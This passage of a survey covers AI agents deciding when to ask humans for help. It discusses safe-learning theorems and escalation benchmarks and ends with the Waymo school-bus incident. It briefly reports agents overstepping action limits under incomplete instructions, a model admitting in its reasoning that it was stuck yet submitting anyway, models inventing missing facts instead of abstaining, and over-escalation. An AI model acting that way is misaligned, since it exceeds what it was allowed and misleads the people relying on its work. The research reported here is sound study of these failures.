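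Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Trying one reveals the answer, but by then the agent can no longer change the outcome.

### When a few questions are not enough

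Asking a mentor for help does not always guarantee safety. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, even an agent with a perfectly safe mentor must either keep querying at a steady rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

The proof divides the range of inputs from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. Knowing the safe action in one section gives no information about any other section. The wrong action is riskiest in the middle of a section and harmless at the edges, so the risk never jumps.

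Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and the wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and has to guess in them. It makes about 450,000 mistakes with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

No single mistake in this example is very dangerous, but there are too many of them. The proof works only if the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps. If there were as many sections as steps, each mistake would do so little harm that even an agent that was always wrong would avoid catastrophe about 78% of the time.

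### Learning from a mentor with a simple policy

The mentor in the proof follows an arbitrary pattern, which the agent can learn only one section at a time. The positive result excludes such mentors by assuming that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn.

One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the policies in a class can produce every combination of answers. If the warden refuses everything above some weight, the class of possible weight limits has a VC dimension of 1, because a limit can admit or refuse any single arrival, but no limit admits the heavier of two arrivals and refuses the lighter. In the negative result, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it grows without bound.

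A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary picks the exact inputs, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner. This dimension is infinite for weight limits on a continuous scale, because the adversary can defeat a gate that is learning the limit by always sending something heavier than everything the warden has admitted and lighter than everything the warden has refused.

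The algorithm starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the class and gives each policy equal weight. At each step, it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, it queries the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. It picks a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and notes the action that policy proposes.
3. It finds the nearest recorded input on which the mentor took that same action.
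4. If the distance exceeds a threshold ε, it queries the mentor and records the input and the answer. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The third step resembles a nearest-neighbour detector, but it ignores records whose action differs from the proposed one. If the gate's policy proposes admitting a horse and the warden has only refused horses, those refusals do not make the proposal familiar.

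Acting on a nearby record is safe only if the mentor's action for one input is nearly as good for a similar one. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalisation. For any inputs x and x′, it requires that

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The left side is the difference in safety on input x between the mentor's action for x and the mentor's action for x′. The constant L limits how quickly this difference can grow as x and x′ get farther apart. If L is 2 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, reusing the mentor's action for x′ on x adds at most two percentage points of risk.

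Each mistake therefore adds at most Lε to the risk, so the total added risk is at most Lε times the number of mistakes. For a longer run, the designer chooses a smaller ε. The table shows how the bounds in the later work by Plaut and colleagues change with run length when a single number describes each input. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the trend is meaningful.

| Steps | Random queries | Share of steps | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk |
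|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 32,000 | 3.2% | 32 | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.01% | 1% |

The number of mistakes keeps growing, but the risk from each one falls faster. Unfamiliar inputs add only about 100 queries in the first row and 10,000 in the last row, because a bounded range can hold only a limited number of inputs that are far apart.

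Total regret approaches zero as the planned length of the run increases, but it doesn't shrink during a run, because the agent can't undo risks it has already taken. A gate that will operate for a century therefore has to be more cautious on its first day than one that will operate for a month.

The bounds are much weaker when inputs have many dimensions. With ten dimensions and 100 million steps, the same calculation gives random queries on 43% of steps and a total added risk of 43%. Reaching 1% would take $10^{44}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly for this reason. They suggest that an initial set of data could reduce the number of queries.

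### Actions that change what comes next

In the first model, regret compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs. But after an agent drives into a ditch, its inputs differ from those of a mentor who stayed on the road. If regret compares their choices only from inside the ditch, the agent may appear to be doing as well as anyone could.

The extension to irreversible dynamics uses a Markov decision process, a model in which each action affects the probability of each possible next state. Plaut and colleagues run the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret now includes the loss on every later step.

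The same algorithm works here if the mentor's action in a similar state leads to nearly the same probabilities for what happens next. With rewards between 0 and 1, a mistake that puts the agent on a worse path can reduce its reward by at most one unit per step. The total loss is therefore at most roughly T times the total added risk of leaving the mentor's path. This bound is 10% of 10,000 steps, or 1,000 units, in the first row of the table, and 1% of 100 million steps, or a million units, in the last row.

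The average loss per step approaches zero, but the total loss can grow, so this guarantee is weaker than the one for avoiding catastrophe alone. It is still an advance, because earlier guarantees of this kind covered only cases with finitely many states, where an agent with enough time could ask about every state.

### Two ambulances at the gate

Suppose an ambulance crew wants to eat lunch in the park, and the warden turns them away. The next day the same ambulance arrives with its blue light flashing because a jogger has collapsed. The pictures of the two arrivals differ by a few dozen pixels, but the gate should now let the ambulance in. If the gate treats the pictures as similar and refuses again, the jogger may die.

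Local generalisation allows verdicts to change suddenly if the wrong verdict is nearly harmless at the point of change. If a bridge in the park has a limit of three tonnes, the warden should refuse a van that is one kilogram over, but admitting it adds hardly any risk. Wrongly refusing the ambulance, however, is dangerous even at the point of change. If refusing it adds 50 percentage points of risk and the pictures are 0.01 apart, L must be at least 50, and the bound on total added risk becomes 50 times as large as with an L of 1.

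Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 millimetres. They reply that spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres are then not really similar, and that a better representation would place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to have this representation or know L, as long as a suitable one exists and the agent can measure the distance to the nearest relevant record.

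The reply is correct, but most of the difficulty is in measuring that distance. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs perfect distances, and compare this to needing a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which nobody has. A detector that treats a blue light as a major difference already reflects a judgment about what matters at the gate. For a novel case, people may not have made that judgment yet. If the crew hears about the jogger by radio and arrives without the light, the two pictures may be identical, in which case no representation of them can distinguish the two cases.

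Some such assumption is necessary, however. If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent can guarantee this with few queries, even when the mentor's policy class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are well spread out.

### The mentor as the benchmark

Zero regret means only that the agent is as safe as its mentor. Real mentors make mistakes, which the agent learns to copy. If the mentor has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe on each step, its chance of avoiding one for 10,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000, and an agent with zero regret does equally badly. Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that people should perhaps avoid an application if they can't find one.

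*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) uses a more demanding benchmark. Its algorithm learns to correct an expert's answers instead of always following them, and eventually outperforms plain deferral if correction brings a steady enough gain. But the system needs evidence from another source about which answers were wrong, and it can't safely collect that evidence by trial and error when mistakes are irreparable.

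On Hart's view, the right benchmark for an unsettled case is the decision of a mentor with the authority to choose. But the theorems also assume that the mentor's policy stays fixed. A warden who admits a horse and regrets it a few days later doesn't have a fixed policy, and wardens are probably most likely to change their minds about new kinds of cases.

### Answering only when certain

An older approach, in *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), requires that, with high probability, all of a learner's answers are accurate. The learner may instead output "I don't know", and it then observes the right answer. An adversary can choose the inputs, but the true rule must belong to a class given to the learner in advance. The theory bounds the number of times the learner outputs "I don't know".

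The simplest algorithm keeps a list of every rule that fits the answers so far. If the rules all agree on a new case, it answers. Otherwise, it asks a human and deletes the rules that were wrong. Each question removes at least one rule, so a list of N rules leads to at most N − 1 questions. Suppose the gate's list contains "refuse whatever has wheels", "refuse whatever has an engine" and "refuse whatever endangers or disturbs visitors". The gate asks about a bicycle, and the warden's "admit" removes the first rule. It then asks about the memorial truck, and another "admit" removes the second. After that, the gate never needs to ask again, provided that the last rule is the true one and the gate can tell what endangers or disturbs visitors.

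This corresponds to an infinite penalty for error in Chow's rule, as *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) observes. The threshold for acting rises to 100%, and the number of questions can become enormous. Suppose the council has banned one person, whom the gate can identify only by a 20-digit binary number. The gate has to ask about every new visitor until it meets the banned one, which could take more than a million questions.

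*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, shows that permitting a few mistakes can greatly reduce the number of questions. If one mistake is allowed, the gate never has to ask, because it can admit everyone until it wrongly admits the banned visitor. For any list of 1,000 rules, one permitted mistake reduces the maximum number of questions from 999 to about 45. This is a good trade if the visitor was banned for littering, but not if he was banned for arson. Local generalisation instead allows more mistakes but limits the harm each can do.

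### Pessimism about unprecedented events

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that doesn't need a measure of similarity. The agent assigns probabilities to a possibly infinite list of world-models, which are complete hypotheses about how the environment responds to actions. It takes the most probable models until their total probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%, and chooses the plan whose worst-case reward across those models is highest.

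To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour according to their probabilities. It defers if following the mentor looks better than its own pessimistic plan by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

The method assumes that the list contains the true world-model, that a second list contains the mentor's policy, and that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive amount. Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually reaches at least the mentor's, and that the probability of a query approaches zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one gives twice the reward, the agent learns to favour that one.

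Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For each such event E, the agent's list of models includes one that matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no evidence can favor the true model over this one. If β is high enough, this model stays among those the agent considers, so any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. As a result, with high probability, the agent never causes E for the first time, although the mentor might. Nobody has to describe E in advance, but E must be simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

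The required pessimism can be extreme. If the agent initially gives the true model a probability of 1%, and the model in which E is disastrous a hundredth of that, β must be 99.9999% for the theorem to guarantee 99% safety. The theorem protects against good first events as well as bad ones, and it no longer applies once the mentor has caused the event. Cohen and Hutter give no finite bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and the full method is computationally intractable. Plaut and colleagues used distances instead of Bayesian inference partly to avoid this intractability.

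### Abstaining without a mentor

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies a system that can abstain but cannot ask for help. It receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled new inputs, which an adversary may have chosen. The true labelling rule must belong to a class with finite VC dimension and stay the same for the new inputs.

The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier. It then searches the same class of classifiers for a second one that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. The system abstains on inputs where the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no such classifier.

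The batch is essential because an adversary who finds one error can repeat it thousands of times, and each copy looks normal by itself. At the park gate, the riders from the new riding school might cause the same kind of repeated error without any adversary. If the gate's rule is wrong about them, another rule could fit all the old arrivals but disagree with the gate's rule about the riders, and Rejectron would abstain on them.

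The theory limits wrong answers on the new inputs and abstentions on inputs like the training data. For a class with a VC dimension of 1, a million labelled examples and a million new inputs give at most about 2.2% errors and 1.1% abstentions, with 95% confidence. Abstentions on the new inputs have no such limit, because the system may have to reject all of them if they are nothing like the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that rejections can fall unevenly on groups missing from the training data. A 2.2% error rate would still allow 220 mistakes in 10,000 cases, which is too many if any one of them could be irreparable.

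Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, return to irreparable harm, but their agent has no mentor. Abstaining is always worth zero, while acting can bring a limited gain or an unlimited loss. They assume that acting is beneficial on the most familiar input and that its value changes gradually with distance from that input. An agent that acts on the first input without checking how unfamiliar it is can have infinite expected regret. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar input and stops acting where the results show harm. Its average regret approaches zero when the inputs come from one fixed distribution. But if every input is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret approaches zero, because an agent that abstains never learns which inputs were safe.

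## Do language models hand over the right cases?

The algorithms with proven guarantees follow rules that their designers specified for when to ask for help. Most language models follow no such rules. When they ask depends on their training and the prompt, so they have to be tested to find out.

### How sure a model has to be

*Act or Escalate* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on five collections of recorded human decisions. In four of them, the models predicted whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. The fifth collection, used as a side test, covered choices about which group of people a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash.

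In the first turn of each test, the model read a case and made a prediction. In the second, it saw that prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. Most cases came with a statement of how well a simple rule had worked on similar ones, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. This figure stands in for the model's own estimate of its accuracy, so the remaining differences between models should mostly reflect how high that estimate must be before each one acts.

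All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but their escalation rates differed widely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's rates and calculated the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The last column of the table shows how many reviews a mistake would have to be worth for that behaviour to make sense, calculated by applying the cost threshold in reverse.

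| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of a mistake, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no value fits |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no value fits |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its cases even if it were always right. The thresholds are rough because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily. Model size doesn't predict the thresholds. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

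None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompt didn't specify how to weigh mistakes against reviews. But if a company switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions, its system would go from treating a mistake as worth 11 reviews to treating it as worth two.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then left out the accuracy figure to infer the models' estimates of their own accuracy. For example, if a model escalated 30% of cases without the figure and also 30% when the stated accuracy was 85%, they inferred a self-estimate of 85%. These implied estimates were higher than the models' real accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. The models' average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their real average accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

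GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but they were 38 points too low on one type of loan and 27 points too high on one type of comment. Such errors shift the threshold for escalating a case by the same amount.

This inference is indirect, however, because it assumes that a model responds to its own estimate as it would to a figure stated in the prompt. A model might escalate less when the prompt doesn't mention errors.

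### Telling a model what mistakes cost

Another version of the prompt set the penalty for a wrong answer at four times the penalty for escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. The table shows how often two models made the choice this threshold requires.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62% | 65% |
| Costs stated | 64% | 76% |
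| More reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 79% | 87% |

The first and third rows are a harsh test because the models had no way of knowing the cost ratio. Reasoning alone didn't help Qwen3.5-9B, because the model made better predictions but also escalated less, and so acted too often. Stating the costs made a real difference to this model only when it could also reason about them.

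Fine-tuning worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of applying the cost threshold, which meant reading the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalating if the result was above one. After training on three collections, the model made the right choice almost every time, including on film ratings, which it had not been trained on.

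Without the accuracy figure in the prompt, the score fell from 100% to about 84% on hotel bookings and loans. The model still followed the steps and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually somewhere between 75% and 85%. An invented 80% often does no harm, because a more accurate estimate would usually lead to the same choices. With that figure, the model acts if a mistake is twice as bad as a review and escalates if it is twenty times as bad. When a mistake is four times as bad, the threshold is 75%, so an error in the invented figure can easily change the choice. In those cases, the model was right only 48–68% of the time.

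A novel case puts the trained model in much the same position, because there is no record of accuracy on cases like it. The model has learned how to use an accuracy figure, but not how to find one or recognise when none exists.

The experiment also doesn't test unsettled cases, because every case has a recorded answer. A lender either approved the loan or didn't, and the model is right if it predicts which. In an unsettled case, the person with authority hasn't decided yet, so there is no answer to compare the prediction with. A test of such cases would have to score whether the model hands them over. For example, it could give a model the council's three rules and a series of cases involving bicycles and horses, then count how many the model passes to the warden, regardless of what it would have guessed.

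The crash dilemmas come closest to this. Six models escalated 68–98% of them with an accuracy figure and 71–100% without one. Qwen3.5-9B, normally one of the least cautious, escalated 68% even though 61% of its predictions were right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju take this as a sign that the models recognise questions with no objectively correct answer. They may be right, but the models could also be reacting to the subject of death, in which case they would be no more careful with questions about less serious subjects, such as bicycles.

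### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention directly, using 20 collections of questions that include more than 35,000 a model should not answer definitively. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or depend on personal opinion. Others leave out a necessary fact, as when someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. The researchers also made new questions by removing everything except the final question from mathematics and science problems. A model counted as abstaining if it said "I don't know", asked for the missing fact, or gave a clear warning.

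Results for the 20 models varied widely between collections. Some models abstained almost perfectly on a set of well-known unknowns but almost never on a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size made hardly any difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) abstained about equally well.

Kirichenko and colleagues expected that training a model to reason might help it notice when a question has no answer. They compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had improved accuracy. Letting one of the models reason at greater length raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The model often made up the missing fact and carried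 on.

The models' reasoning often contained doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, part of the remedy is to get models to act on these doubts. In *AbstentionBench*, a prompt that described when to abstain helped, with little increase in needless abstention.

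These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and both reasoning models in the main comparison were fairly small. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The language model that judged the answers agreed with people 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The 24% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for current models, though later tests found that agents also noted doubts and then ignored them.

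### Why guessing pays

The way developers score language models may be one reason the models guess when they should abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare the models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer should still guess, because a guess might earn a point and can't lose one. The researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

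Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can reliably answer 60 and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One abstains when unsure, and the other always guesses.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Score with 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | −28 |

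Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model that guesses scores eight points higher than the one that abstains and looks like the better model, even though it makes 32 errors and the other makes none. Guessing raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right, because a wrong guess loses no points.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence target t and that an error cost t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that an answer is right, answering is worth

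$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average. This is positive only when p is greater than t. A target of 50% requires a penalty of 1, a target of 75% a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and a target of 90% a penalty of 9. The scheme is Chow's threshold in the form of an exam. With a penalty of 3, a wrong answer falls four points short of a right one and an abstention falls one point short, so a mistake is as bad as four abstentions.

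One paper examined ten popular tests and found that nine score answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth gives partial credit. The paper argues that adding a special test for false answers would not change much while developers still compete on the nine.

*AbstentionBench* has some evidence that rewards of this kind affect behaviour. Kirichenko and colleagues tested versions of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, saved after each stage of its training. Abstention mostly improved over the first two stages, in which the model learned from example answers and then from comparisons between answers. It fell after the third, which rewarded answers that a program verified as correct. But scoring can't be the only cause. On questions with missing facts, abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage, possibly because the examples contained few such questions.

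Penalizing errors is also a limited remedy for unsettled cases. Kalai and colleagues point out that their definition of an error does not cover a case where someone asks about phones without saying they mean landlines. It also does not cover the bicycle at the gate, because nobody has decided the right answer.

### Agents with incomplete instructions

An agent working through a long task has more chances to ask than a model answering one question, and more ways to go wrong if it doesn't. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume*, tested agents on software faults whose descriptions lacked important details. A single agent fixed 61.2% of them, and a system that separated detecting missing information from writing code fixed 69.4%. The split system asked little on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the single agent apparently failed to use an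 ability it had.

Language models seem to find it harder to recognise that information is missing than to use it once the user supplies it. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones, but that interacting with the user improved their results by up to 74%. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods which let the model decide whether to ask, including Edwards and Schuster's, often miss necessary questions. Its own method generates many possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change what the program does. With every method limited to five questions, it struck a better balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding needless ones than the other methods did on all four agents tested.

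Missing details can also lead agents to do things they shouldn't. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions for running and deploying software. In 56–68% of runs, an agent overstepped at least one limit on its actions. Hints about how much damage an action could cause barely made the agents less likely to act, which is worrying because an agent should need more confidence to act when a mistake could do more harm.

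Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built the most detailed of these tests. They took 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, and put three to five gaps in each. Missing facts made up 42% of the gaps, ambiguous requests 36% and contradictions 22%. One database task involved "quick" pit stops without defining "quick", and one specification gave administrators a privilege that another source denied them. These two gaps resemble the vague term and the conflicting rules at the park gate, so the test is more relevant to unsettled cases than a test of recorded loans.

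The agents could ask a simulated person questions, but the person answered only if the question targeted one of the gaps. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed in at least one of three attempts and the share of gaps it asked about.

| Model | Queries: all information given | Queries: must ask | Gaps found | Software: all information given | Software: must ask | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
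| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The drop in completed tasks exaggerates how poor the agents' judgment was, because an agent had to resolve every gap to complete a task. An agent that independently finds each gap 80% of the time will find all four in a task only 41% of the time. The simulated person was also stricter than most colleagues, replying "irrelevant question" to anything too broad. The share of gaps found is a fairer measure, but every model still found less than 40% of the gaps in software tasks.

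Models could also do badly by asking too much. Trinh and colleagues therefore combined the share of gaps found (recall) with the share of questions that were relevant (precision):

$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, for a score of 14.5%. On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found more of the gaps than the GPT models but scored lower, because only 26% of its questions were relevant.

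The models failed in different ways. The GPT models mostly proceeded confidently on a false assumption, and the option to ask hardly changed what they did. Claude more often noticed that something was wrong. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Training can improve the questions a model asks. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by giving it 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap, deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and adding a bonus based on the share of gaps it found. Even without the bonus, asking a question raises the expected score if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions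 on software tasks, and training on software tasks improved its questions on database queries, so it had probably learned something more general than a list of typical gaps. The evaluation used only 30 new tasks of each kind.

The newest models do well at asking clarifying questions when told to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent first questioned a simulated client and then built the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra's software passed every test in 67% of the jobs, Claude Opus 5's in 63% and Claude Fable 5.1's in 60%.

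The researchers measured the effect of the questions on two weaker models. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the jobs with no access to the client, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it received the full requirements at the start, so its questions closed a little over 60% of the gap. Agents also misunderstood some answers, misstating 3–6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained, depending on the model. The instructions required the agents to clarify important details, so these results don't show whether the models would have chosen to ask without that requirement.

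### Early and late questions

How much a question helps also depends on when the answer arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at set points in the work, without waiting for the agents to ask. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts, for two kinds of missing information and two kinds of task.

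| What was missing | Never supplied | At 10% of the work | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tasks with software tools | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Data source, short tasks with software tools | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Data source, code repair | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

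Their explanation is that a mistaken goal affects every later action, while a missing data source affects only some steps, and the agent may find the source on its own. In the short tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 70% the information was useless.

Gulati and colleagues also conclude that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none, but the table doesn't support this as a general rule. In code repair, late answers still helped a lot, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can undo other actions. The clearest harm is in the second row, at 90%. Each row covers only 18–28 task-model pairs, so a difference of eight points could be chance.

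An agent can't always ask early, either. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%, because most of the gaps became visible only after it started work. An agent should probably confirm the goal before doing much and ask about details as they come up. Before taking an action it can't reverse, it should deal with any doubts that affect that action.

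In a second study, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide whether to ask questions during simulated office tasks, with 100 sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When they asked, GPT-5.2 was on average 43% of the way through and Claude 50%, too late for most questions about the goal. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems odd because the instructions were incomplete in every session and it asked in only about half. It did ask more questions per session than Claude and completed fewer tasks, 3% compared with 11%. But these tasks were hard even with full instructions, so the difference in completion may have little to do with the questions.

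### Coding agents in everyday use

Tests with planted gaps can't show how often agents ask for clarification in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software vendor that summarised the study, the agent asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

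Anthropic also had Claude classify why the agent stopped. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 21% of stops were to collect test results or diagnostic information, 12% to request passwords or other access, and 11% to get approval. Only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, so most stops had little to do with unclear instructions. Some of the choices between approaches may have been unsettled cases, where the instructions left the decision open, but the agent could probably have settled many others acceptably by itself.

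A higher rate of questions on harder tasks is consistent with an agent having some sense of its own uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the agent asked about the right things. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. Field data also can't reveal missed escalations, because a session in which the agent silently made a wrong assumption looks like one in which it had nothing to ask.

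Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. In tests, however, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both often failed to ask about missing information. Because the policy concerns ambiguous tasks, it also doesn't cover cases where a clear rule has an absurd result, such as a ban on vehicles that keeps out an ambulance.

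## How good are the human answers, and does frequent asking make them worse?

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, met a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, so the law required other drivers to stop, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to do so. It then sent a question to a remote human agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, but there was no crash.

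These facts come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has not yet determined the cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Texas has a clear rule about stopped school buses, so this was a settled case, and the car lacked only a fact. It stopped, asked a person and followed the answer, which is roughly the right procedure under the theory of asking, but the answer made things worse.

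### What a yes-or-no question leaves out

The question in Austin combined two conditions. A "no" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the agent couldn't see any signals in the picture. The NTSB has not explained why the agent said no. A bare "no" doesn't convey the reason, so the car can't distinguish a confident correction from an answer based on a poor view.

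A true answer to a narrow question can also lead to the wrong action. Suppose the ambulance for the collapsed jogger reaches the park gate without its light on, and the warden is asked, "Is this an ambulance with its blue light flashing?" The warden answers "no", and the gate stays shut. The warden may know about the jogger, but can't mention it in a yes-or-no answer. A reviewer limited to such answers can correct the system's error about the fact in the question, but not its assumption that this fact decides the case.

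The car's own evidence matters as well. Suppose a car is 90% sure that it is facing a school bus with active signals, and remote agents give the wrong answer 5% of the time. If the agent says no, the chance that the signals are active is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.05}{0.9\times0.05+0.1\times0.95}\approx 32\%$$

A car that treats a single "no" as final would then drive past a loading bus about one time in three. If a second agent, whose errors are independent of the first's, also says no, the chance falls to 2.4%. The car should require more evidence for a "no" than for a "yes", because a wrong "yes" only keeps it waiting for about a minute.

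### Approving commands all day

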